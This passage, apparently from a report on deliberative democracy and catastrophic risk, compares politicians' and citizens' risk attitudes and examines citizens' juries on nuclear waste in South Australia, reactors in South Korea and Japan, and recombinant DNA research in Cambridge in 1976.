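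In an experiment, members of the Dutch parliament made the errors that prospect theory predicts, but to a somewhat smaller extent than other people (Linde and Vis, *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, 2017). In particular, they were less inclined than students to overweight very small odds (Vis and Stolwijk, *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*). If this carries over to disasters, a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death will alarm politicians less than it alarms jurors. The jurors would then be more cautious, partly because they gave a small probability too much weight, and a good briefing might reduce the difference.

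In an experiment reported in *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero (2007) found that politicians were less averse to risk than students when they stood to gain, but less willing to gamble when they faced losses. The second result conflicts with that of the disease task, in which politicians gambled more than citizens to avoid deaths. Students are younger than most voters and more educated than many, so they are a poor substitute for a jury drawn by lot.

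### Evidence that politicians resemble everyone else

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments that researchers had run on both elites, such as politicians, civil servants or military officers, and members of the public or students. Each experiment varied something, such as the wording of a question, and measured how much people's answers changed. The two groups' responses differed clearly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, or 12%. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the result but found a weakness in it. Most of the experiments had hardly changed anybody's answers, so the two groups had little opportunity to differ. Where the public's answers clearly changed, elites responded differently 43% of the time, though there were only 28 such cases.

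Kertzer's finding is also compatible with politicians taking more risks than the public. In the disease task, the wording affected both groups almost equally, but politicians were more willing to take risks to begin with. Kertzer compared how the groups responded, and that method would count this result as showing no gap.

In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) tested whether politicians' values differ from the public's. They invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to an experiment, and 423 took part. Each politician saw how five citizens had ranked three political foundations, whose names the researchers hid, and chose which foundation would receive €30. A choice could please the largest number of people or spare as many as possible from their least-favoured result. Politicians put more weight on sparing people their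 least-favoured result. Well over a thousand members of the public faced the same choices and did so to about the same extent.

In a second task, participants decided which payment options another citizen could choose from. Most politicians removed options that paid sooner but less overall. Members of the public did this slightly more often, although they believed that politicians interfered more. If people misjudge politicians in this way, they may also exaggerate how reckless politicians are.

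Concern for the worst-off could make both politicians and citizens cautious about technologies that benefit most people and endanger a few. But the experiment involved only small sums and no gambles, so the two groups could share this concern and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

### Why elections can discourage prevention

Even if politicians and voters had the same attitude to risk, elections could make politicians neglect a danger. Suppose a mayor can build a flood barrier that will last 50 years, in a town with a 1% chance of a severe flood each year. The chance of such a flood is about 40% over the barrier's lifetime but only 4% over the mayor's four-year term, while the mayor's opponents can complain about the cost straight away.

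In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra used American data on disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, so a government that set its spending to win votes would spend far too little on preparedness.

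Later research supports the part of this finding about relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) found that the German government's response to the Elbe flood of 2002 raised the governing party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the next election, in 2005. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents and governors for storm damage, but responded much more to what those officials did about it. When a president refused a governor's request for aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained votes.

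The finding about preparedness is harder to interpret. Voters may give no credit for preparedness because they do not value it or because they never hear about it. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may withhold credit because they cannot tell necessary protection from spending that mainly benefits contractors. If this is the reason, an independent jury could help an honest official by confirming that the protection is worth its cost.

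Voters can also believe in a danger without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some may think that politicians can do nothing about the risk. Whatever the reason, a candidate who promised to reduce it could expect few votes for doing so.

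Politicians' short time horizon doesn't seem to come from their own preferences. Sheffer and colleagues also asked politicians and citizens how large a return would persuade them to wait two years for it. The average answer was 14.3 for politicians and 14.6 for citizens, where a lower figure means more patience. Mentioning an election made no clear difference. This fits the view that politicians neglect prevention because of their incentives, although the election was hypothetical and so put no one's job at risk.

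### Reminders of the voters

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, tested whether thinking about voters changes how politicians handle risk. They gave 440 local politicians in the United States a version of the disease task. For some, the instructions stressed that the decision was public and could affect their chances of re-election. This made them more likely to gamble, but only if they intended to run again.

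In the disease task, politicians may choose the gamble out of fear of voters rather than recklessness. The safe programme guarantees 400 deaths, for which voters can blame whoever chose it, while the gamble offers some chance that nobody dies. The same fear could push a politician away from the gamble when the safe option involves no deaths.

Some members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel read that they sat on their parliament's health committee, which would vote on the programmes. Of these, 54% gambled, compared with 60% of those who did not read this, a difference well within the range of chance. The committee version did not mention an election, which may be why its effect differed from that of the American reminder.

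Confidence about re-election may matter too. In Sheffer and Loewen (2019), *Online Appendix for “Electoral Confidence, Overconfidence, and Risky Behavior”*, the politicians who most overestimated their chances of re-election, judged by their party's electoral position, were more likely to gamble. The result is based on 139 politicians, and it was weaker when the researchers measured overconfidence against the outcome of the next election instead. Overconfidence might also lead people to gamble even if they faced no election.

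### Why fear of blame can make officials too cautious

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. A health minister who approves a drug that kills 100 people will probably face an inquiry, but if the minister delays a drug that would have saved 1,000, most of the families affected will never find out that it could have helped.

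Suppose a new technology would save 1,000 lives but had a 1% chance of causing an accident that killed 5,000 people. The risk of an accident amounts to 50 deaths on average, so approving the technology would save a net 950 lives on average. The minister might still refuse, because voters would remember an accident but would never know whom the technology could have saved. A jury that approved it would be less cautious than the minister, at least about accidents.

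Fear of blame can also make officials careless. They can avoid blame by not commissioning a study that might reveal a danger, or by leaving the decision to an agency. If the harm takes 30 years to appear, they will probably have left office. The political penalty also has a limit, because a minister can lose office only once. An accident that killed a million people would hardly do more damage to the minister's career than one that killed a thousand, and human extinction would leave no voters to blame anyone. Fear of blame should therefore protect best against accidents that are visible and come soon, and least against the largest catastrophes.

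In two further experiments by Sheffer and colleagues, politicians stuck to a policy more than citizens did when it was presented as the status quo, which could make them slow to accept a new technology. They were also more willing to continue a struggling project. When a hypothetical $500 million loan programme had returned less than planned and needed another $100 million, 84% of politicians voted to extend it, compared with 71% of citizens. A government might similarly hesitate to approve its first reactor and then refuse to abandon one that was half built. However, the size of the loan programme's shortfall made little difference to the answers, so politicians may just have liked the programme more than citizens did.

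Officials pander when they follow public opinion against their own judgement. *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure* examines this problem in local government. Pandering makes officials more cautious about a technology when the public fears it more than they do, and less cautious when the public fears it less. A nuclear accident, for instance, could reverse the effect by making the public more afraid of nuclear power.

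### What surveys about AI compare

No known survey from 2025 or 2026 has asked legislators and the public the same question about a possible AI catastrophe, though there are plenty of figures for the public. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control.

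Most voters also think that the Trump administration and Congress are less worried about AI risks than they should be, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The poll measured only what voters believe about politicians, and the German payment experiment shows that such beliefs can be wrong.

British evidence compares public opinion with government policy. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, reports that the public wanted much stricter rules than the government did. In the poll of 2,344 adults, 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted a ban on developing AI smarter than humans (Slashdot, *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*, 2025). But ministers also have to consider investment, allies and the cost of enforcement,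 which poll respondents can ignore. A member of parliament might privately agree with the 60% and still vote with the government. Comparisons between climate assemblies and government plans have the same weakness.

Some legislators have also shown concern. The campaign group ControlAI persuaded British politicians to sign a statement on the risks of AI, and two debates on superintelligence and extinction followed in the House of Lords, as *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* describes. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, to a cyber security bill. The politicians who signed the statement are not a random sample, and most had probably heard mainly one side of the argument, so their number does not show how worried the average legislator is.

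There is little research on officials' own views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, reports finding only one earlier study of American policymakers' views on AI. The earlier study asked 690 local officials mainly about uses such as autonomous vehicles and surgery.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe a technology, its benefits and an accident that would kill a million people. They could then ask legislators and a random sample of citizens how likely the accident would have to be before they would stop the project. To see how much fear of voters matters, they could ask half of each group to imagine that their answers would be public.

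### When a juror takes the decision

Replacing an elected official with a juror changes both who decides and the incentives they face. In the German survey, voters rated themselves as less willing to take risks than politicians rated themselves, which suggests that the change in who decides would favour caution. But people who volunteer for a jury may be bolder or more cautious than voters in general.

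The second change could make jurors either more or less cautious than officials. Without voters to please, a juror has less reason to neglect a rare danger, but also less reason to block a technology for fear of blame. In the American experiment, the reminder of accountability did not affect politicians who did not intend to run again. Jurors also have no election to win, but they have never held office, so the comparison is loose.

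People may not want unelected people to decide for them, even when they would benefit. Woon (2014) tested this in a laboratory game in which elections gave the players acting as politicians a reason to pander. Participants preferred to keep the elections or make the decisions themselves, even though removing the elections would have raised expected payoffs. A jury with real power over a dangerous technology might meet the same resistance, even if it decided well.

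In all of these studies, the politicians and citizens answered as individuals, without questioning witnesses or discussing the choice with a group. The experiments give some idea of the attitudes that politicians and jurors would bring to a decision about a catastrophe, but not of what a jury would decide after hearing a week of evidence and deliberating.

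## Citizens' juries on nuclear power and nuclear waste

In 2016 a citizens' jury in South Australia considered whether the state should take in other countries' nuclear waste. The state's premier wanted to explore the idea, but two-thirds of the jurors rejected it. A year later a panel in South Korea considered two half-built reactors that the president had promised to scrap, and about three-fifths of its members voted to finish them. Unlike the politicians and citizens in the risk experiments, both panels spent weeks on a real project and questioned people who knew it. The Australian jurors were more cautious about nuclear risk than the premier, while the Korean panel was less cautious than the president.

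### South Australia and the world's nuclear waste

In May 2016 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, advised South Australia to pursue facilities for storing and burying used nuclear fuel from other countries. The state would earn money by importing 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* by Green, who opposed the plan. The state was short of jobs, and Premier Jay Weatherill's government gave its officials six months to consult the public. In *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, Carson (2017) thinks two years would have been about right. Her review is fairly critical, although she was research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which oversaw the juries.

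A first jury of 52 people met in June and July. Their task was to read the commission's report and pick out the issues the whole state should discuss, and they did not have to reach a verdict on the waste. Both the jurors and the government were pleased with the result. Officials then held more than 200 public sessions and collected comments online.

The second jury met for six days, over three weekends in October and November. Carson puts its size at 328, including some members of the first jury. Most news reports gave 350, which may have been the recruitment target. The organisers matched the jurors to the population demographically, but not by attitude to nuclear waste. The jury's remit was to answer the question "Under what circumstances, if any, could South Australia pursue the ..." to store and dispose of foreign waste. The word "opportunity" favoured the project a little, although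 "if any" left jurors free to refuse it.

The jurors heard from Aboriginal representatives, people from the nuclear industry, and specialists in economics, safety and the environment. A market research company that had surveyed the state also gave them access to its data, so they could look up what other South Australians thought.

Carson thought the fourth day went best. Jurors spent an hour in groups of seven telling one another what they had learned, then did the same at new tables. Small groups then wrote down the best arguments for and against the project. The jurors sorted these into themes, and each group drafted a page on one theme, trying to express what the whole jury thought. They had a good draft by evening.

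On 6 November the jurors gave Weatherill a 50-page report. Two-thirds did not want the state to take the waste "under any circumstances", while the other third would have pursued the project on certain conditions. The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the majority's concerns as consent, economics, trust and safety. The jurors doubted the financial case, thought they had too little information to approve the project, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented. Many also wanted the state to stop spending public money on the idea. Carson believes that only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, so nearly all those who raised Aboriginal consent were defending other people's right to refuse.

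### Complaints about the jury

Supporters of the project thought the jury was biased against it. Nigel McBride, who headed the business lobby Business SA, called the report rushed and said that small organisations with "very strong negative agendas" had skewed the process. He thought jurors had too little time to learn the subject and so "defaulted to fear", according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*.

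The jury's own minority report raised the more specific problem that the organisers had announced the question before asking for volunteers, which gave people with a grievance against nuclear waste a particular reason to sign up. *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, an industry-side commentary from World Nuclear News, likewise describes the jury as weighted towards people who had opted in. Chance alone cannot explain the result, because the margin of error for a true random sample of 328 is about 5 percentage points. Self-selection could explain it, even if the public were evenly divided, if opponents were twice as likely as supporters to volunteer.

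Carson replies that about 5% of the jurors held strong views, roughly the share expected in the wider community. That counts against a takeover by activists, but people with a mild dislike of the project may still have been keener to volunteer. To rule this out, the organisers would have needed to ask people's opinion when they invited them and use the answers to select the jury.

A few committed members can affect a group. In the later stages, some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no. Carson compares this to wearing a "GUILTY" pin on a criminal jury. The foundation noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Some undecided jurors may have given way to the faction, and others may have kept quiet, but nobody knows how many votes the pressure changed.

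The government's own conduct probably hurt its case as well. Against the foundation's advice, its agency had distributed leaflets and other material promoting the project. Jurors showed these to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided, so they had evidence to the contrary when Weatherill came to assure them that it had not. On the first day, speakers mostly defended how the royal commission had worked, because activists had attacked its integrity. They spent too little time on what the state would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium, several hundred metres underground. This left less time for the rest of the programme, and jurors had to frame their questions from less information than the organisers had planned.

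Late sessions on the fifth day left less time for writing, and Carson concedes that the final report was below the usual standard. The foundation also lacked final say over the process. It shared responsibility with an advisory board whose members knew about criminal juries, medical research and market research but not about citizens' juries. The foundation and the board first met on the morning the first jury began.

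Opponents of the project distrusted the process too. Green calls the jury part of an attempt to manufacture support and accuses the royal commission of a strong pro-nuclear bias. Some participants alleged that newDemocracy's founder had energy interests that favoured a yes verdict. In fact, his family's company had invested in solar power and left that business in 2014. The foundation was unsure whether an organiser should correct such a rumour, and did not.

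With hindsight, Carson would have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people for three or four days and then brought them together. Each jury could have chosen different witnesses, and a faction in one jury would have had less chance to influence the other juries before they formed a view.

### South Korea and two half-built reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017, after promising to phase out nuclear power and stop construction of Shin-Gori 5 and 6, two reactors near the south-eastern city of Ulsan. The 2011 Fukushima accident had alarmed many South Koreans, and in 2016 the strongest earthquake ever recorded in the country struck less than 50 kilometres from the site. The Diplomat (2017) reported that almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the plant, compared with 160,000 around Fukushima. The nuclear industry had also lost much of the public's trust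 because its staff had covered up a power failure at a nearby plant and falsified safety documents for reactor parts.

But the project was already 28.8% complete, and the state-run operator and its partners had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). On 27 June the cabinet suspended work and announced that a public deliberation would settle the matter. Moon promised to follow the outcome "no matter what", as Jung reports in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*.

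South Korea's government took more care over neutrality than South Australia's had. *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) describes how the government chose the committee that ran the process. Neutral institutions nominated 29 people, none of them energy specialists or interested parties. The nuclear industry and anti-nuclear groups then struck out 12 names, and eight of the remaining 17 joined a chairman appointed by the prime minister.

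The committee used a form of deliberative poll. It surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, and between 5,000 and 6,000 said they were willing to take part. From these it drew 500, balanced by sex, age and whether they supported the reactors, opposed them or were undecided. Balancing by opinion largely removes the objection raised against the Australian jury, because a side with keener volunteers could not gain extra seats. The committee excluded people who lived near the plant. They would have suffered most in an accident, but many had also expected jobs and payments from the project, so it is hard to guess which way their absence affected the vote.

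The 478 people who came to an orientation on 16 September had about a month to study. They received a 70-page book in which each side wrote its own chapter, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order. They could watch 11 online lectures and put questions to experts from both sides. Participedia reports a 92% participation rate for the lectures. Specialists checked the figures in the book, but nobody vetted the other arguments. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that the opponents accepted two of its side's 19 objections to their chapter and allowed five more as footnotes. If the remaining 12 claims were false, as the society maintained, they should have helped the opponents, who lost.

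From 13 to 15 October, 471 of the participants met at a residential centre. In each of four sessions, the two sides gave presentations, groups of nine or ten people talked for an hour, and each group then put one question to each side. Many participants said afterwards that an hour was too short, especially because they spent much of it agreeing on their questions.

### The four surveys

The committee kept its survey results secret until the end so that earlier answers would not influence later ones. Kim and Bae (2021) give the dates in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation*.

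| Survey | Date | Respondents | Main use or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 August to 9 September | 20,006 members of the public | Recorded opinions, from which the committee drew the panel |
| Second | 16 September | Panel at the orientation | Taken before members received the book |
| Third | 13 October | Panel at the start of the weekend | About 130 undecided |
| Fourth | 15 October | Panel at the end | About 13 undecided; in the final count, 59.5% for finishing the reactors and 40.5% for stopping them |

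The final count was 275 people to 196, or 58.4% to 41.6%. The committee presumably weighted the answers slightly to match the population. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about nine in ten of those still undecided after a month of reading had decided by the end of the weekend. Most of those who began undecided came to favour finishing the reactors, according to *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018).

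The committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, said support had grown in every age group, most sharply among people in their twenties and thirties. Support would have grown somewhat even if the balance between the two sides had stayed the same, because undecided people who make up their minds add to both totals.

The panel also seems to have been more favourable to the reactors than the wider public had been at the start. In July, Gallup Korea found 37% for building them and 41% against, and support reached 40 to 42% in August, according to Aju Daily's *Public opinion split over proposed shutdown of two nuclear reactors*. Among people with an opinion, 47% were in favour in July, 12 points lower than on the panel. This difference is only a rough measure of the effect of deliberation, because Gallup's respondents could decline to choose and the public was following televised debates in the meantime.

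On the country's long-term policy, 53.2% of the panel wanted to reduce nuclear power, 35.5% to keep it at its current level and 9.7% to expand it, so the panel did not endorse nuclear power in general. The published totals guarantee only that about 13% of the panel wanted both to finish the reactors and to reduce nuclear power, since the 59.5% who voted to finish and the 53.2% who wanted a reduction add up to 112.7%. Many commentators nonetheless concluded that the same majority wanted to finish the reactors and then scale nuclear power down. If everyone who voted to stop the reactors also wanted less nuclear power, as seems likely, most of those who voted to finish them did not want a reduction. The fairly small group that wanted both may then have decided both questions.

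### Did the last speech sway the panel?

Each side made a final presentation just before the fourth survey. *Compensation to Local Residents* (Kim and Yim, 2018) argues that one of these speeches biased the answers participants wrote in their own words about what the government should do after the decision. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that the last speaker swayed the vote, but the vote was a different part of the survey.

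Kim and Yim sorted these answers by topic. Nuclear power came up 485 times and renewable energy 268 times. Local people, companies and land came third with 189 mentions, although the reading material and debates had barely covered them. One online lecture had spent about five seconds on the subject. In the final presentation, however, a speaker for the anti-nuclear side had described residents near another plant who had camped in protest for years, asking for help to move away. Kim and Yim conclude that participants gave too much weight to what they had heard last.

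This is possible, but the answers have a simpler explanation. Of the 189 mentions, 119 came from answers about what to do if the project stopped. The most common requests in those answers were to compensate residents and local companies, which would lose income if the reactors were never built. Participants could have thought of that without the speech, and the study had no comparison group that didn't hear it. The speech came from the side that lost, so any votes it won would have narrowed the majority for the reactors.

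### Japan after Fukushima

Five years before the Korean poll, Japan's government used a deliberative poll for the broader question of how much of the country's electricity should come from nuclear power in 2030. Participants considered shares of zero, 15%, and 20 to 25%. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* gives the results.

| Option | First survey | After background materials | After the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
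| No nuclear power | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| 20 to 25% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

Support for the 15% option fell by about one point overall, so most of the people who moved to the zero option had probably been undecided. About 60% of the rise in support for the zero option came after participants received the materials but before they met at the forum to discuss them. The poll took place a year after the Fukushima accident, so a briefing on nuclear power was bound to remind people of it.

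In September 2012 Japanese ministers announced the goal of ending nuclear power during the 2030s, but the cabinet did not fully adopt the plan. The Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December and abandoned the goal.

Matsui (2020) compares the two countries' polls. In both, many participants wanted less nuclear power in the long term. The Korean vote looks bolder mainly because it also covered two specific reactors on which the country had already spent a great deal.

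### Why the verdicts differed

In 2020, another Korean panel, made up of residents of the area around the Wolseong nuclear plant, considered whether the plant should get more storage for its spent fuel. Without it, the plant faced a shutdown. Asia Business Daily's *Wolseong Nuclear Plant Avoids Shutdown* reports that support for the storage rose from 58.6% at the orientation to 80% after three weeks of study, and to 81.4% after the final discussions.

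| Panel | Decision | Already in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2012 | Nuclear share of electricity in 2030 | Existing reactors | 46.7% for zero |
| South Australia, 2016 | Import foreign waste | No facility | Two-thirds against in all circumstances |
| Shin-Gori, 2017 | Finish two reactors | 28.8% of the project | 59.5% for finishing |
| Wolseong, 2020 | Add storage for spent fuel | A working plant and its waste | 81.4% in favour |

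The Australians and the Wolseong residents reached opposite conclusions about storing dangerous waste. At Wolseong the waste was already there, and refusing to store more would have closed the plant. South Australians could refuse and lose only potential income. In all three decisions about a particular site, the panel chose the option that changed existing arrangements least. The Japanese participants did not, but their target was 18 years away and did not require them to close anything that year.

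People disagreed about what the status quo was at Shin-Gori. Some commentators complained that Moon had pressed the panel to vote no by stopping work before it met. Kim and Bae cite the opposite criticism, that the money already spent forced a yes. The argument about costs was partly sound. The money already spent was a poor reason to continue, because it was gone either way, but with over a quarter of the project complete, finishing it would provide electricity for less than building a new reactor. The Diplomat also puts the total loss from cancelling at $2.3 billion, $0.9 billion more than the builders had spent. The panel could still avoid that extra cost, presumably owed to contractors, by voting to continue.

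The effect of trust is harder to assess. Many Australian jurors distrusted the state government and cited this as a reason for refusing. Koreans had at least as much reason to distrust their nuclear industry, given the falsified documents, yet most of the panel voted to let it finish the reactors. The Korean participants may have trusted the process because opponents of the reactors had helped choose the committee and had written a chapter of the book. In Adelaide, people who suspected the government of promoting the project could cite its leaflets as evidence. Jurors who suspect that somebody is withholding evidence have good reason to refuse, so oversight may affect a verdict as much as the facts about the hazard do.

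The formats also differed. The Australians wrote a joint report in a room where some members displayed their votes on their name tags, while the Koreans answered a private questionnaire. If the Koreans had voted by show of hands after two members gave emotional speeches about Fukushima, the result might have been closer.

Neither case offers a single official view to compare with the panel's. The Australian jury was more cautious about nuclear waste than Weatherill, but within about a week the leader of the opposition had also declared the plan dead. The Korean panel was less cautious about reactor accidents than Moon, but it agreed with the main opposition party, which demanded that he apologise for the damage the suspension had caused. Had the other party been in power, the jury in each country might have agreed with the government. The Korean outcome also differs from the experiments,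 in which politicians were keener than citizens to continue a struggling project, because the president wanted to abandon the project and the citizens kept it going.

### How much of this concerned catastrophe?

Three of the Australian jury's four main concerns were the lack of Aboriginal consent, the doubtful economics and the government's conduct. A juror could object to any of these even if the waste were harmless. The fourth was safety, and the published summaries do not show how many jurors would have rejected the project for that reason alone. The verdict is better evidence that a jury will reject a project it distrusts than that a jury is especially afraid of catastrophe.

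The refusal also protected only South Australia. The 138,000 tonnes of waste stayed in the countries that had produced it, possibly in less secure storage. The remit concerned South Australia's choice, so a jury that cared about the total danger to humanity might have needed a different question.

Catastrophe was one of the main subjects at Shin-Gori, where one of the four sessions dealt with safety and the environment. Participants gave safety an average importance of 6.7 out of 7, ahead of a stable energy supply (6.33) and the environment (6.29), yet most voted to finish the reactors. Since nearly everyone thought safety very important, the vote depended on what else they valued. Kim, Lee and Ngumo, who work at a graduate school linked to the state power company, found that people who put more weight on safety and the environment tended to vote for stopping, while those who put more weight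 on a stable and cheap supply tended to vote for finishing. According to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*, the committee named stability of supply as a prime reason for the result.

Participants who wanted to finish the reactors may still have worried about an accident. They may have believed the operator's assurance that the plant could withstand earthquakes. When participants were asked what should accompany the reactors, the most common answer was stronger safety measures, chosen by 33.1%. Stopping construction would also have removed only part of the danger. Six reactors were already running in the area and two more were due to start in 2018, so the choice was between eight reactors and ten. A participant who feared an accident could reasonably think that better supervision of all ten would do more good than cancelling two.

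The Korean case is the stronger evidence on how lay people weigh a possible catastrophe, because the panel's members had studied the risk for a month and matched the public in their initial opinions. They took the danger seriously and accepted it in exchange for benefits they considered large. However, even the worst reactor accident would leave most of the country's people alive, so their decision doesn't show that they would accept a similar chance of human extinction.

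### What happened to the projects

Weatherill at first suggested the debate was not over, because the government had to consider all the community's views. In 2017 he called the plan "dead" and said a Labor government would not pursue it, according to an anti-nuclear campaigner's article on the website linksunten. McBride, the business leader who had criticised the jury, credited the jury and the opposition jointly with the outcome.

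Moon kept his word and announced on 22 October 2017, two days after the committee reported, that work on Shin-Gori 5 and 6 would resume. He also repeated that the country would build no further reactors, in line with the panel's preference for less nuclear power. The operator had put the cost of the three-month suspension at about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The first reactor was originally due to start in March 2021, but both were still under construction that July. Some supporters of Moon's policy blamed the remit for the result. The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a longtime advocate of public involvement in such decisions, called the resumption "ridiculous".

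The panel's advice on the reactors has lasted longer than its advice on energy policy. By January 2026 the government's electricity plan again included new nuclear plants. In two polls for the climate and energy ministry that month, 69.6% and 61.9% of South Koreans wanted the plans to go ahead, and about 60% considered nuclear power safe, as Asia Business Daily and Financial News' *Over 60% of the public supports nuclear power plants* (2026) report. The respondents had not deliberated and were asked a different question from the one in 2017, so the polls do not show that a new panel would reverse the 2017 panel's preference for less nuclear power. But the panel stated that preference for the following decades after meeting for one month, and no later government had promised to follow it.

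## Lay panels on gene splicing and animal organ transplants

A new infection could spread worldwide from one laboratory or hospital, while a reactor accident does most of its harm near the reactor. Lay panels have considered the danger of such an infection at least twice. In 1976 a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied whether scientists could safely splice genes in the city. It unanimously allowed the research under strict conditions. In 2001 six citizen forums across Canada discussed transplants of animal organs, which might carry a pig virus into the human population. Participants split almost evenly on whether to go ahead, and in the end none supported doing so without conditions.

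### The vote in Cambridge

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and cause a new disease. Molecular biologists themselves put off the riskiest experiments in 1974 and met the next year at Asilomar, California, to discuss safety. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how securely they contained organisms. A P3 laboratory controls who enters and uses low air pressure to keep organisms in. A P4 laboratory adds airlocks, showers and treatment of waste and air.

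Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings and asked scientists whether there was "zero risk of danger", which none of them could promise. He then proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city, according to Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025).

The council instead voted 5 to 4 to pause only P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wanted a much wider pause and complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides at the hearings. The council later extended the pause into 1977.

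### A board of residents

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He appointed residents from different walks of life. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two camps would try to win over the neutral ones. He had also rejected a board of scientists because few who understood the subject were undecided about it.

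The panel's members were far from a random sample. They included a former mayor, a former councillor who had chaired the health and hospitals committee, a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. None of them did biological research. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic, had ties to Science for the People, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). The city's health commissioner was the first chairman but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which seems to have left eight voting members.

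People with this much civic experience were probably more willing than most jurors to challenge a professor. In *Dealing With Experts*, Park and Thacher (1977) doubt that a randomly selected committee would do as well unless some members had practice in not deferring to experts.

Sullivan limited the board to considering whether P3 research might harm public health in the city and reviewing matters such as how laboratories would handle a fire. It met twice a week for about four months. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Most citizens' juries have far less time. The witnesses included NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, members of Science for the People and laboratory technicians. The technicians were useful because they knew how closely people followed safety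 rules day to day.

The board saw itself as a citizens' court and wanted the scientists to prove "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many of the scientists' assurances relied on analogies and very little data, and that some board members doubted whether results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

### Permission with extra safeguards

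In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with additional rules. The most important, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Laboratories also had to monitor for escaped organisms, and the city would set up its own biohazards committee. The board asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry, pay for health checks and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that researchers could detect diseases that took years to appear.

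The weakened strain protects people even if the laboratory's doors and filters fail. Suppose an organism escapes from 1 experiment in 1,000, and 1 escaped organism in 1,000 survives long enough to infect somebody. If the two failures are independent, an experiment has a 1 in a million chance of causing an infection. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, thought this protection came "at not much trouble to the researcher". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the rules would make even P4 experiments safe enough.

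Meselson nonetheless praised the board's work, as did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research. *A Controversy On Tape*, a recent history of the dispute, quotes Rae Goodell's judgement that people largely considered the process democratic and its outcome reasonable.

In February the council voted down Vellucci's proposed ban and then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted in favour but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The ordinance prohibited P4 research and covered privately funded work, which the NIH guidelines did not. Some scientists found it restrictive. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade experiments the federal rules allowed him to do.

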